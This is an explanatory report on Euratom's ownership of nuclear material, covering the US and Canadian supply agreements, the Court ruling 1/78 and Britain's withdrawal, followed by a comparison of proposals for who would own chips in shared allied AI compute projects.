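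| Construction | Up to $350 million without fuel: about $215 million from utilities and other European sources, and up to $135 million as an American loan that Euratom would lend on |
| Research | A ten-year programme, with about $50 million from each side in the first five years |
| Enriched uranium | Up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235, not counting material sent back |
| Fuel guarantees | The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission would cover some of the extra cost if fuel elements were too expensive or failed early |
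| Surplus plutonium | The United States would buy it for up to ten years of a reactor's operation if the IAEA did not |

The amount of uranium was 50% more than Eisenhower had offered the whole non-communist world in February 1956. The guarantees may have mattered as much to utilities, because nobody yet knew how long fuel would last in a large commercial reactor.

The partners built less than they had planned. In 1961 Mathijsen expected one reactor, instead of the planned five, to be running by the end of 1963, and perhaps two more by the end of 1965. The programme eventually produced three plants, at Garigliano in Italy, Gundremmingen in West Germany and Chooz in France. Their combined capacity was between 600 and 700 megawatts, about two-thirds of the target. The last two began supplying power only in 1966 and 1967.

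According to Mathijsen, the shortfall arose because the expected shortage of conventional fuel had not arrived and some of the conditions for taking part were unattractive. The U.S. State Department also noted a coal surplus in the Community and the discovery of new energy reserves. The American loan made reactors easier to finance, but a utility with plenty of cheap coal had little reason to borrow.

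### American fuel under European inspection

The United States usually sent its own inspectors, but it agreed to rely on Euratom's, even though they had not yet inspected anything.

The United States required the Commission to approve the design of plants that used American material, require records and reports, store unused material and give its inspectors access at all times. American experts would help set up the control system, and officials from each side would visit the other to compare standards. Further cooperation depended on both sides being satisfied with the system. Britain and Canada also accepted Euratom's control in their own 1959 agreements. Mathijsen described all three countries' acceptance as an exception to the suppliers' usual policy.

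Euratom guaranteed that nobody would use the American material and equipment, or any plutonium made with them, for military purposes. The Americans obtained for their own uranium the peaceful-use rule that Monnet had failed to get into the treaty, so France could not use American fuel in its weapons programme.

Under the single agreement, the United States also treated the Community as one territory. Users needed US approval to send material outside the Community's control, but not to move it between member states. A German utility could therefore send spent American fuel to a French reprocessing plant without US approval. If each country had relied on a separate agreement, the shipment would probably have required that approval.

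### One owner, and two kinds of title

The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission sold the uranium to the Community, which kept title under the treaty and distributed it to users. The agreement allowed deferred payment, but the Community had to return uranium to the Americans if it defaulted. It also promised not to give anyone else rights that would interfere with that return. An owner could make that promise more credibly than an agent acting for several utilities, each with its own creditors. The Americans had one buyer to pursue over a debt and one body to hold responsible if material went missing.

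The ownership clause made the Community a convenient customer, but it could also have prevented the Community from leasing fuel. If the American government had leased uranium to Europe, as it did to power companies at home, it and the Community would both have claimed title to the same fuel. A sale with deferred payment avoided this conflict and, like a lease, spared users some of the initial cost. But leasing was still the cheapest way to obtain fuel, and Mathijsen devised his theory of administrative ownership partly to permit it.

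### Congress demands a say over reprocessing

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada and the United States then tightened their export rules. In March 1978 the U.S. Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which required a consent right over reprocessing, meaning that nobody could reprocess fuel exported from the United States without American approval. The U.S. Code's *Renegotiation of agreements for cooperation* required the President to "vigorously seek" the new terms for material already covered by older agreements.

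Euratom's agreements gave the Americans no such right. Congress allowed trade with Euratom to continue until 10 March 1980 if the Community agreed to negotiate. After that, the President could extend the exemption for only a year at a time, and only if he determined that ending cooperation would seriously harm American non-proliferation aims or endanger the country's security.

In July 1978 Euratom agreed to "discussions", provided they left out reprocessing until an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle was complete. Carter (1980), in *Exports of Nuclear Fuels*, told Congress that the two sides had held two rounds of talks and would begin discussing substantive issues that April. He extended the exemption because he thought the United States had to prove itself a reliable supplier. He and the next three presidents renewed it every year until 1995.

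The deadline was a weak threat because all the Community's members traded under the same agreements, so the President could not carry it out against only one of them. Ending those agreements would also have hurt American exporters and allies at a time when the United States wanted European support for stricter rules elsewhere. Euratom could therefore keep negotiating without losing anything.

### The agreement of 1996

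The main 1960 agreement was due to expire on 31 December 1995, and the President's annual extensions could not prolong it. Negotiators held fifteen formal meetings, starting in March 1992, according to the European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement* (1995). The Commission asked the Americans to waive the disputed requirements of the 1978 act. Secretary of State Warren Christopher refused in June 1994 but promised to be flexible.

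European companies feared that American consent rights would spread through their plants in ways they could not predict. In 1994 the European Union held an average of 341 tonnes of plutonium, of which about 31 per cent was subject to American conditions:

341 × 0.31 ≈ 106 tonnes

The United States had wanted its conditions to cover non-American material that European plants processed in certain ways, but it gave up that claim. Europe reprocessed spent fuel for Japan and Switzerland, and much of that fuel had come from the United States. The Commission estimated that if the agreement lapsed for many years, European business worth up to 10 billion ECU could be at risk, and the United States might lose a similar amount.

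The negotiators granted the consent right but largely neutralised it. The United States received a right to approve reprocessing, but in the same agreement it approved reprocessing in advance for plants on agreed lists. European plants could enrich American uranium to as much as 20 per cent without asking. The United States could suspend its advance approval only if there was objective evidence of a fundamental breach of non-proliferation rules, or a serious and direct threat to the safeguards or physical security of a plant. Even then, Euratom would keep its old rights over a quantity of material equal to its stock when the new agreement began.

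Officials described this compromise differently to different audiences. The Commission assured the Council that the American approval was in practice irrevocable. *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996), a report by the U.S. Congress's General Accounting Office, found that the text met the legal requirement for American approval and let the United States suspend that approval. Both descriptions were defensible, but the Commission's was the better guide to daily practice, because a power that the United States can use only after a grave breach gives it little influence over ordinary decisions about reprocessing.

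A serious argument against approving so much in advance was that a government could not easily reverse a thirty-year approval of reprocessing if the political situation changed. *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard* (2022), from Brookings, a Washington research institute, holds that Congress wanted rights of approval "secured, not given away for the long-term". GAO had nevertheless found comparable approvals for Sweden, Norway and Finland legally permissible, because those countries would send their spent fuel to states that already had nuclear weapons. It urged more care where plutonium would go to states without nuclear weapons, which included most of Euratom's members.

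The United States also accepted limited information from Euratom. Euratom would report each year the total amount of American-origin material it held, but GAO told Congress that the figures would not show how much was in each country or plant. With separate national agreements, the United States could have asked for national totals.

President Bill Clinton sent the agreement to Congress on 29 November 1995, which left too little time for approval before the old one expired. The new agreement took effect on 12 April 1996, according to GAO, after a gap of more than three months. The Commission had predicted that a short lapse would cause European companies some trouble but no major damage.

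The initial thirty-year term ended in April 2026. The agreement extends automatically for five years at a time, so unless either side gave notice, it is now in its first extension, which runs until April 2031.

### Canada cuts off supplies

Canada applied the pressure that American presidents kept postponing. At the beginning of 1977, it stopped uranium shipments to the Community until Euratom accepted stricter Canadian rules. They settled the dispute on 16 January 1978 in an exchange of letters, published as Euratom's *Amendment to the Agreement of 6 October 1959* (1978).

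Euratom promised that nobody would use Canadian material for any nuclear explosive, including one described as peaceful. It also accepted that users could reprocess the material, enrich it above 20 per cent or store the resulting plutonium only on conditions agreed in writing. Canada had therefore established the principle of a consent right about a year after stopping supplies, while the United States took eighteen years to do the same.

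The actual conditions were much milder than the principle. Under an interim arrangement, Euratom had to notify Canada before reprocessing and consult it about safeguards and the risk of nuclear weapons spreading. Existing and planned European plants could go ahead with reprocessing if the need arose. Canada limited its exports to roughly what the Community needed at the time, so users could not build up large stocks before the two sides agreed on permanent rules. Another exchange of letters replaced the interim arrangement in December 1981.

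Canada treated the Community only partly as one customer. It had no difficulty with the seven members without nuclear weapons, because IAEA inspectors had started checking their material in 1977. Britain had a limited time to bring its own IAEA agreement into force. France could enrich or reprocess Canadian uranium for others but promised not to use any itself until it had an inspection agreement too. These distinctions were sensible, but Canada had not made them during the embargo, when utilities in all nine member states lost their Canadian deliveries, including those whose governments had already accepted what Canada wanted.

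Canada mainly sold natural uranium, which Euratom did not own. Euratom could still negotiate for all its members, promise peaceful use and send inspectors to check, because its powers over agreements, supply and safeguards also covered natural uranium.

### Ruling 1/78

In Ruling 1/78, of 14 November 1978, the Court of Justice held that member states could join the planned IAEA convention against nuclear theft and sabotage only if the Community did too. The legal issue, according to the summary of the European Court of Justice's *Draft Convention of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1978), was whether a power to make rules inside the Community implied a power to make international agreements on the same subject. The Court relied on the Community's supply and safeguards powers and on the Community's ownership of material that thieves might take. Ownership alone would have supported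 only part of the ruling, because the convention's final text also covers natural uranium once it is no longer ore, which the Community did not own. The Community also could not have joined without its members, because the convention requires countries to prosecute or extradite offenders, and only the member states had criminal courts and police.

British ministers read the ruling narrowly. Tony Benn, the energy secretary, told parliament that the Community had to be "associated" with its members' acceptance of the convention, but that Britain remained responsible for protecting material on its territory (Hansard, 1979).

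The Court could not make other countries accept Euratom as a party. The European Commission's *Participation Euratom in the International Convention* (1979) describes extensive bargaining at the final meetings in Vienna, which 58 states attended. The states agreed to admit international organisations made up of sovereign states, but required Euratom to list the articles that did not apply to it. The drafters also had to rewrite the dispute procedure, because Euratom cannot be a party to a case at the International Court of Justice.

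Joint membership was slow to arrange. The Commission concluded from Article 102 that the Community and its members should deposit their approvals together, which meant waiting for the slowest government. They deposited them in September 1991, more than four years after the convention took effect. The ruling protected the Community's role but delayed the date on which its members were bound by rules against nuclear theft.

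In a later case the Court reached a similar result without relying on ownership. When Euratom joined an international convention on nuclear safety, the Council declared that the Community had authority over only a few of the subjects the convention covered. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Court annulled part of this declaration because the Community's task of protecting public health also gave it authority over the safety of nuclear plants.

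### Ownership, market size or American policy?

American policy best explains the 1958 agreement. The Community had almost no nuclear industry, its inspectors had no experience, and it could not threaten to buy elsewhere on the same scale. The American government wanted a united Western Europe and a successful example of peaceful nuclear cooperation. The U.S. State Department ranked the programme with the founding of the IAEA among the most important projects under Eisenhower's plan to share civil nuclear technology. In the memorandum, the two sides described it as a new kind of cooperation among allies "on a fully equal footing". An ordinary customer of the Community's size would be unlikely to have received equal status or the right to inspect itself.

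By the 1990s the Community had much more bargaining power. From 1980 to 1994 the United States exported about 32,600 tonnes of nuclear materials to Euratom, nearly three times as much as to Japan, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation*. In the same years Japan sent Euratom about 37 tonnes of American-origin plutonium. European reprocessing plants had become important to America's other customers, so a breakdown would have disrupted trade well beyond Europe. The Community also depended much less on American fuel than in 1958, because Urenco and Eurodif could enrich uranium for its utilities.

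The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1995), the American nuclear regulator, advised Clinton to accept the agreement. It cited Euratom's strong non-proliferation record and advanced nuclear industry, but not common ownership. Japan had obtained thirty years' advance approval for reprocessing in its 1988 agreement with the United States, even though no common body owned its fuel.

Negotiating together probably helped the Community's smaller members more than its large ones. Japan's example shows that a large country with a good record could get similar terms by itself, and France or West Germany might have done so. The European Commission judged the 1996 terms better than those in the separate American agreements of Austria, Finland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden. The Commission was trying to win approval for its own work, but its judgment is plausible because a utility in Finland now shared the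 protection France had secured for its reprocessing industry.

The 1958 uranium sale is the strongest evidence for ownership. The Americans wanted a buyer that would hold the uranium, owe the money and return the fuel if it did not pay, and Community title suited this well. They could have achieved much the same with a Community guarantee and contracts with each utility, though with more paperwork. In May 1956 they had asked only for an owner's authority over the fuel, not for ownership itself.

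## What happened to the Community's property when Britain left?

Britain's departure from Euratom ended the Community's ownership of more than 100 tonnes of plutonium. The Community received no payment, and nobody had to move the material, because title passed to those who already had the right to use it. British officials had to do far more work to replace Euratom's inspectors and its agreements with supplier countries than to transfer title.

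After the referendum of June 2016, the British government gave notice on 29 March 2017 that it would leave Euratom as well as the EU. Ministers said the two were "uniquely legally joined" because they shared institutions such as the Court of Justice. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills argued in *The UK's relationship with Euratom* that the government had no legal duty to leave both. The nuclear industry wanted to stay in, but an attempt in Parliament to keep Britain in Euratom failed by 49 votes. Britain left on 31 January 2020, but Euratom's rules still applied there until a transition period ended on 31 December.

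### What Britain held

Most of the plutonium is at Sellafield in north-west England, where British plants reprocessed spent fuel for customers at home and abroad. Britain had 140.9 tonnes of separated civil plutonium at the end of 2024, according to ONR's *2024 annual figures for holdings of civil unirradiated plutonium United Kingdom*. That was more than a third of the world's declared stock. The total at the end of 2020 was probably slightly lower, because reprocessing continued until 2022. Spent fuel in Britain contained about another 31 tonnes of plutonium.

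Britain also had 734 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the end of 2021, the year after the transfer, according to ONR. The amount of low-enriched uranium is harder to determine because the published total of 135,400 tonnes also includes natural and depleted uranium, which the Community never owned.

Foreign bodies owned 24.1 tonnes of the plutonium in 2024. The International Panel on Fissile Materials attributes 21.7 tonnes of this to Japan and 1.6 tonnes to Italy. British plants had extracted most of the Japanese plutonium from fuel that Japanese utilities sent for reprocessing. Article 75 exempts such orders, so the Community probably never owned it. On the 2024 figures, the Community's title would have covered roughly the rest:

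140.9 − 21.7 ≈ 119 tonnes

Governments and companies had long talked about this plutonium as if its users owned it. Between 2012 and January 2017, Britain took over about 8.5 tonnes from holders in Germany, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Spain, according to figures collected in *Nuclear Fission over Euratom exit* (Lowry, 2017). Ministers announced these deals as changes of ownership. Read literally, Article 86 meant that the Community owned the plutonium before and after each deal, and only the right to use it changed hands. The Supply Agency had to agree to the 2017 transactions, so its power over contracts had a practical effect that the Community's legal ownership did not.

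### The negotiating papers of 2017

The EU's negotiating directives of 22 May 2017 called for an agreement on who would own Euratom's fissile material and safeguards equipment in Britain, according to a minister's statement to Parliament, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament. The European Commission's *Position paper transmitted to EU27 on nuclear materials and safeguard equipment (Euratom)* (2017) of 23 June dealt with the same two subjects. The hardest point in the talks was material in Britain that companies or governments in the other 27 member states had the right to use.

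On 13 July 2017, the UK government proposed in *Nuclear materials and safeguards issues* that title to material in Britain should pass to whoever had the right to use it, whatever their nationality. The government did not claim the material for the state. British holders of material in the EU would gain title to it when they exported it to Britain.

Britain also wanted supply contracts already approved by the Agency and the Commission to stay valid without new approvals. It was willing to consider taking over the safeguards equipment at a fair value. Each country would remain responsible for the spent fuel and waste it had produced, and Britain would keep its right to return foreign waste after processing, according to World Nuclear News' *UK government charts legal route out of Euratom*.

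Some British officials saw that last right as a bargaining tool. The Financial Times reported that they hoped questions about foreign radioactive material in Britain would make the EU more cooperative, and an adviser imagined a boatload of plutonium arriving in Antwerp. Lowry called the threat empty because Britain had already taken over much of the European plutonium. He was largely right about the plutonium, since little besides Italy's share remained, but Britain still held waste from reprocessing European fuel.

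By March 2018 the negotiators had agreed on every Euratom question in this first stage of the talks except special fissile material, according to the *Quarterly update to Parliament on the Government's progress on the UK's exit* (2018) from Britain's business and energy department (BEIS). BEIS reported in its next update that they had settled the remaining article, on the Community's rights over EU holders' material in Britain, by late June.

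### Who became the owner

Articles 79 to 85 of the *Agreement on the withdrawal of the United Kingdom* cover Euratom. Under Article 83, special fissile material in Britain stopped being Community property at the end of the transition and became the property of whoever had the unlimited right to use and consume it. The effect depended on the material and its holder:

| Material in Britain | Owner before the transfer | Owner afterwards |
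|---|---|---|
| Civil plutonium and enriched uranium with a British holder | Community | The British holder |
| The same material with a holder in an EU member state | Community | The EU holder, with continuing Community powers |
| Any Community-owned material with a holder from another country | Community | The foreign holder |
| Material exempt under Article 75, probably including most of Japan's plutonium | The foreign customer | No change |
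| Natural and depleted uranium | Whoever owned it under national law | No change |
| Material in military use | Outside Community ownership | No change |

The last negotiation was about the material in the second row. The Community gave up title to this material but can still require holders to deposit it with the Agency or in a store under Commission supervision. The Community can also contract to supply it to anyone in Britain or another non-member country. Exports to non-member countries need permission from the holder's own government. Under a final clause, the Community keeps "any other rights" that would have followed from ownership under Article 86.

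This closely resembles Hallstein's 1956 proposal for an owner's controls without ownership. The agreement's stated reason for it is to protect the common supply policy and the nuclear common market, including the level of safeguards on the material. Once the EU's negotiators had secured these powers, they could give up ownership of the material.

BEIS said the final text was in line with Britain's 2017 position. That was true of legal title to the material, but Britain had not proposed that the Community should keep an owner's powers over anyone's material.

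An Italian holder could now own its plutonium at Sellafield in a way it could not in Italy, where the plutonium would still have belonged to the Community. In February 2025 a British minister announced changes in the ownership of Italian nuclear material (UK Parliament, *Management of Italian nuclear materials in the UK*, 2025). If an Italian holder transfers such material to a British body, Article 83 gives the Community the right to conclude the contract, much as the Agency had approved the sales before Britain left.

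The negotiators left out Britain's proposal on material that British holders kept in the EU, so the ordinary treaty rules continued to apply to that material. This has made little practical difference for plutonium, since ONR recorded no separated British plutonium abroad at the end of 2023 or 2024.

### Payment for equipment but not for plutonium

Article 83 requires no payment for the title to the fuel, but Article 84 requires Britain to pay for Euratom's safeguards equipment, at the value recorded in the EU's accounts for 2020. The Community had bought the equipment with its own money but had paid nothing for its title to the fuel. If it had charged for the title, a utility would have had to pay twice for the same fuel.

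The plutonium might not have sold anyway. It is expensive to guard, and in January 2025 the British government decided to immobilise its own stock at Sellafield by turning it into a stable form for disposal. The enriched uranium in power stations was worth much more, but only to utilities that already had the right to use it as fuel.

### Supply contracts left out

Britain got much less of what it wanted on supply contracts. A British official said in December 2017 that the EU would not discuss them in the first stage of the talks (World Nuclear News, *Brexit talks can now turn to trade, says government official*). No article in the nuclear part of the agreement keeps existing contracts valid. According to the UK government, the non-binding declaration on future relations said only that the Agency "intends to reassess in a timely manner" the contracts it had co-signed. The Institute for Government,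 a London research institute, noted that the declaration gave little further detail.

The Agency kept its power over these contracts after Britain left because that power applies to buyers inside the Community, wherever their supplier is. British law could make a utility the owner of fuel in Britain but could not authorise a German utility to buy British enriched uranium. Britain and Euratom also concluded a separate nuclear cooperation agreement at the end of 2020.

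### A new inspection system

Britain had to replace Euratom's inspectors with a system of its own. Euratom had collected British operators' accounts of their nuclear material and passed them to the IAEA, according to a UK government factsheet. Article 81 of the withdrawal agreement required the British system to match Euratom's in effectiveness and coverage.

ONR estimated that it needed 20 to 25 staff, including at least nine inspectors, to meet Britain's international obligations. In March 2018 it had 13 safeguards officers in training. By then, two recruitment rounds had attracted 112 applicants, six of whom had accepted posts. The Institute for Government estimated that matching Euratom's standard would take a further 20 inspectors and warned that training one took five years. BEIS expected the new system to cost up to £10 million to set up.

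Parliament passed a Nuclear Safeguards Act in June 2018, and ministers made two sets of regulations under the new regime in February 2019. ONR also had to buy an IT system to receive operators' accounts and produce reports for the IAEA and supplier countries. According to the UK government, ONR ran the British system alongside Euratom's for three months, finishing in March 2019. The transition period then gave ONR another 21 months.

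In 2026, ministers were still removing transitional rules left over from Britain's departure and replacing Euratom-style questionnaires on plant design with the IAEA's, according to Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026*.

### New agreements with the IAEA and four suppliers

The IAEA had inspected British plants under an agreement with Britain and Euratom. According to the text of Britain's agreement with Euratom published by the Council of the EU, Britain and the IAEA signed two replacement agreements on 7 June 2018, which took effect at 11 p.m. on 31 December 2020. Britain kept its right to withdraw material for national security reasons, but must notify the IAEA when it does.

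Britain also lost the benefit of Euratom's agreements with other countries. American law forbids significant nuclear trade without a cooperation agreement, and Canada and Australia require one as a matter of policy. The industry wanted new agreements with six countries, but the government gave priority to four and judged that trade with the others could continue without them:

| Country | What Britain arranged |
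|---|---|
| United States | A new agreement, signed on 4 May 2018 |
| Canada | A new agreement |
| Australia | A new agreement |
| Japan | An exchange of notes on 22 February 2019, adapting a British agreement of 1998 |

British officials had held more than 50 meetings or calls with the four governments by March 2018. Basing the new agreements on the principles of Euratom's made the talks easier. Britain concluded the American agreement first because approval by Congress would take the longest. Under Article 82, Britain also had to honour conditions that foreign suppliers had attached to material already in the country. Canadian uranium stored in Britain therefore remained subject to Canada's conditions even though the Community no longer owned or inspected it.

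Two short paragraphs transferred the title, and a third preserved the Community's powers over EU holders' material. Inspection and cooperation required an act of Parliament, trained staff, an IT system and the consent of the IAEA and four foreign governments. Negotiators took about three months longer to agree on the title than on the other Euratom articles because they disagreed about the powers that would survive the transfer.

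### If the talks had failed

In May 2019 a minister told Parliament that the nuclear industry could continue operating "in all situations" (Parallel Parliament, 2019). If Britain had left without a deal after that, it would probably have had working inspections and the foreign agreements it needed, but the ownership of the material would have been unsettled.

The treaty has no rule for dividing the material when a member leaves. Britain could have argued that the Community's title lapsed when its safeguards stopped, since Article 86 covers only material under those safeguards. The Community could have answered that a member does not end another body's ownership by leaving. Parliament could have settled the question within Britain by passing a law that gave title to the holders, and the Community had no way to collect the plutonium from Sellafield.

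The Community's title might have been more useful outside Britain. If a British holder had shipped disputed material abroad, the Community could have tried to claim it as property in a foreign court, the kind of claim Mathijsen described in 1961. A cautious buyer might have refused fuel with two possible owners. The Community would also have had a strong claim to British holders' material inside the EU, because it had the title and its members controlled the stores. Britain likewise had physical control of Italy's plutonium.

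The Community's control over future supplies would have worried British utilities more. If Britain left without new safeguards and agreements with fuel suppliers, it could not import fresh fuel and its nuclear industry would halt, according to evidence in *Brexit*, a House of Lords report on energy security. The energy company Centrica called this the most important possible threat to Britain's energy supply from leaving.

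Britain was also an unusually safe member to release from common ownership, because it already had nuclear weapons and a large surplus of civil plutonium. If a state without nuclear weapons had left with even a few tonnes of plutonium, its neighbours would have cared much more about who inspected it. Euratom's inspectors would have lost their right of entry, even if a court later found that the Community still owned the plutonium, so the neighbours would have had to rely on the IAEA and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

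## Who would own the chips in proposals for allied AI compute?

Proposals for allied AI compute focus more on who funds the chips and where they run than on who owns them. In the main American-led plan, a partnership of governments and companies would buy the chips, but the United States would host them and decide how to use them. Europe already has a working example of common ownership in EuroHPC, a joint body that owns supercomputers in several of its member states.

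### What AI compute is and who has it

Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations on large amounts of data, often for months. Each use of the finished model also takes computing power. Ordinary processors are too slow for this, so developers use specialised chips that do many calculations at once, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of these chips or more, linked by very fast connections.

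Nvidia designs its chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and American cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon host many of them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that only one to three companies can carry out many steps in this supply chain. By comparison, each of the nuclear-related goods that exporting countries jointly control has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

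The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI compute, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent, according to *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025). It also gives totals for October 2025, using data from the research group Epoch AI. The unit is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022.

| Location | AI compute (H100 equivalents) |
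|---|---|
| United States | 1,079,000 |
| China | 231,000 |
| Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain together | 79,000 |

The six American allies in the last row had about 7 per cent as much compute as the United States:

79,000 ÷ 1,079,000 ≈ 7%

The totals are almost certainly too low, because Epoch AI can count only the clusters it knows about. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, cites a report that Microsoft alone was aiming for 1.8 million AI chips by the end of 2024. The shares are more reliable, but they reflect where the machines are rather than who owns them, so an American company's data centre in France counts as French.

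### An American cluster with allied money

Belfield proposes that the United States and its democratic allies train the most advanced models together. The allies might include Britain, France, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Governments and companies would share the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. The partnership would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, then use them to build a cluster and train a model as a pilot. If the pilot succeeded, chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership, and private developers would then have to join it or build smaller models.

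The partnership would buy the chips, but American officials would control them. The cluster would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect it. Belfield considers having the members vote by consensus, with one vote per state, or with extra votes for those that pay more. Each could lead to deadlock or leave the United States in the minority. Belfield therefore expects the American government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its allies.

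Allies would get access to the trained model more easily than to the machines. Users in member countries could use it over the internet, or the partnership could send copies to licensed companies and public agencies in each country. Belfield compares sending copies to a central enrichment plant supplying fuel to nuclear power stations, with inspectors checking that nobody diverts it. For AI, inspectors would look for unauthorised copies of the model and for changes that gave it dangerous abilities.

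An ally could eventually own some of the chips. Belfield expects the partnership to move to a new generation of chips every one or two years, and it could then sell or transfer the old ones to licensed bodies in member states. By then, however, the old chips would no longer be good enough to train the most advanced models.

Allies could also withdraw, and Belfield thinks this threat would push the United States to act in ways that most of them accepted. The threat would be strongest at the start, when the project still needed allied money and equipment. Once the allies had paid for a cluster on American soil, they would have less leverage, because Belfield's proposal includes no terms for refunding their money or dividing the hardware if they left.

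Belfield also considers whether the allies could build a cluster without the United States. They have the Dutch and East Asian chip companies, British and Canadian researchers, and plentiful electricity in France, Canada and Scandinavia. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, so Belfield considers such a cluster a second-best option that may be mainly useful as a bargaining threat.

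### A partnership of mid-sized powers

Abecassis and 28 co-authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, prefer that second option. They want mid-sized powers to develop advanced models without the United States or China. They argue that countries risk losing access to American or Chinese models if they rely on them, and falling behind if they avoid them.

Cost is their main argument for pooling. They project that the price of a leading compute cluster will rise from about $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028, and the cost of a single leading training run from about $0.5 billion to $6.6 billion. They warn that these projections are rough. A country pays to train a model only once, however many people later use it, so several countries can share a cost that would be too high for any one of them.

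The proposal does not specify who would own the machines. The partnership would aim to avoid relying on compute that is outside its member countries or belongs to foreign companies, though it could rent some at first. Members could contribute money, computing capacity, data or researchers, and their access and licensing rights would depend on how much they put in. A government could presumably contribute time on a supercomputer that it continued to own. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight. The proposal does not describe what a departing member could take with it.

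The proposals would put the chips in a few core facilities, fewer than the number of members. This could cause arguments, because each government would probably want its own data centre. But spreading the chips out can slow training. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate sites. Members without a facility would have to trust the hosts to keep giving them access.

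The plan also depends on the United States, because the partnership would have to buy mostly American chips. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that they assume continued access to this hardware. Common ownership would protect members if a foreign cloud company cut off their service, but not from an American refusal to sell them the next generation of chips.

### CERN for AI

CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, is the most popular model for a shared AI project. Twelve countries founded it in 1954, and its members share the cost of particle accelerators that few could afford alone. Researchers and politicians use the phrase "CERN for AI" for quite different projects. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage wants a joint effort to develop AI securely, safely and in the interest of the whole world, while Juijn and colleagues mainly want to make Europe competitive in trustworthy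 AI.

Juijn and colleagues propose about 200,000 Nvidia superchips, each containing two AI chips, on no more than five campuses. They estimate the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. At €65,000 each, the superchips would account for less than half of that:

200,000 × €65,000 = €13 billion

The rest would pay for buildings, cooling, electricity, about 3,000 staff and the connections between the chips. Members would therefore need to agree on who owned the sites and the research as well as the chips.

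The paper says the project could rent chips from foreign cloud companies, but rejects this because it would leave Europe dependent on them. If the project bought the chips, it could also rent them out if its own models failed. The paper suggests sharing the benefits through a shareholder system that favours smaller countries while encouraging larger ones to invest more.

In the follow-up report *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) favour a joint undertaking under EU law, with the member countries in ultimate control. Britain, Switzerland and Canada could join the EU countries as early members. A joint undertaking could own the chips itself.

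Under CERN's founding convention, a country that has left gets no share of any surplus if the remaining members later dissolve the organisation. The surplus goes to those members in proportion to what they have paid. The same rule would discourage members from leaving a shared AI project, but it might also make governments hesitate to put billions of euros into one.

None of these plans is modelled on Euratom. Abecassis and colleagues cite CERN, the aircraft maker Airbus, the satellite organisation Intelsat, the Human Genome Project and the ITER fusion reactor. Belfield borrows from the IAEA, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led combat aircraft programme in which allies share the cost but have limited access to the technology.

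### Supercomputers that EuroHPC owns

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC, already owns computers that its members share. The EU founded it in 2018 to buy supercomputers, mainly for scientific research. Its members are the EU (represented by the Commission), more than thirty countries and several industry associations.

Under a 2021 EU regulation, EuroHPC buys and owns the most powerful machines, and a computing centre in a member country hosts and operates them. The EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running each of these machines, and the host country, or a group of countries, pays the rest. EuroHPC and the host country jointly own mid-range machines, and the EU pays up to 35 per cent of the purchase price.

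Computing time follows the money. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, is a good example because ten other countries joined Finland in paying for it, including Norway, Switzerland and Iceland, which are not in the EU. EuroHPC allocates half of LUMI's time to researchers across Europe, and the eleven countries divide the other half according to their contributions. A country that paid a tenth of the group's share would get a tenth of that half:

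50% × 10% = 5% of the machine's time

The regulation also lets EuroHPC's governing board transfer one of its most powerful computers to the host, sell it to someone else or shut it down, starting five years after EuroHPC accepts the machine. A host that takes it over must pay EuroHPC for its remaining value. EuroHPC's share of a mid-range machine passes to the host once the machine has fully depreciated. These arrangements work partly because old supercomputers are worth little, so nobody has much reason to fight over them.

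EuroHPC's machines were small by the standards of AI companies. Juijn and colleagues counted about 32,000 AI chips in eight supercomputers, most of them from older generations, and estimated that Microsoft's planned stock would have roughly a hundred times their computing power. Since then, Germany's JUPITER has added about 24,000 GPUs. EuroHPC has also set up "AI Factories", which it describes as hubs that use its supercomputing capacity to develop trustworthy AI models (EuroHPC JU, *AI Factories*).

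The answers to the four main questions about ownership differ as follows:

| Plan or body | Who owns the chips? | Who decides how to use them? | Where are they? | What can a member keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield's partnership | The partnership | The American government, after consulting allies | United States | Older chips might go to licensed bodies in member countries |
| Abecassis and colleagues' partnership | Not specified | Appointed managers, with access depending on contributions | A few member countries | Not specified |
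| Juijn and colleagues' CERN for AI | Probably the institution | Its leadership, under the members' control | Up to five campuses | Perhaps a shareholder's part of the benefits |
| EuroHPC's largest machines | EuroHPC | EuroHPC and the paying countries, each for its own share | The host country | The host can buy the machine after five years |

### Seven gigafactories

The EU's next project is much larger and relies more on private money. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories", large data centres for developing advanced AI. It wants them running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Abecassis and colleagues had expected five by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips.

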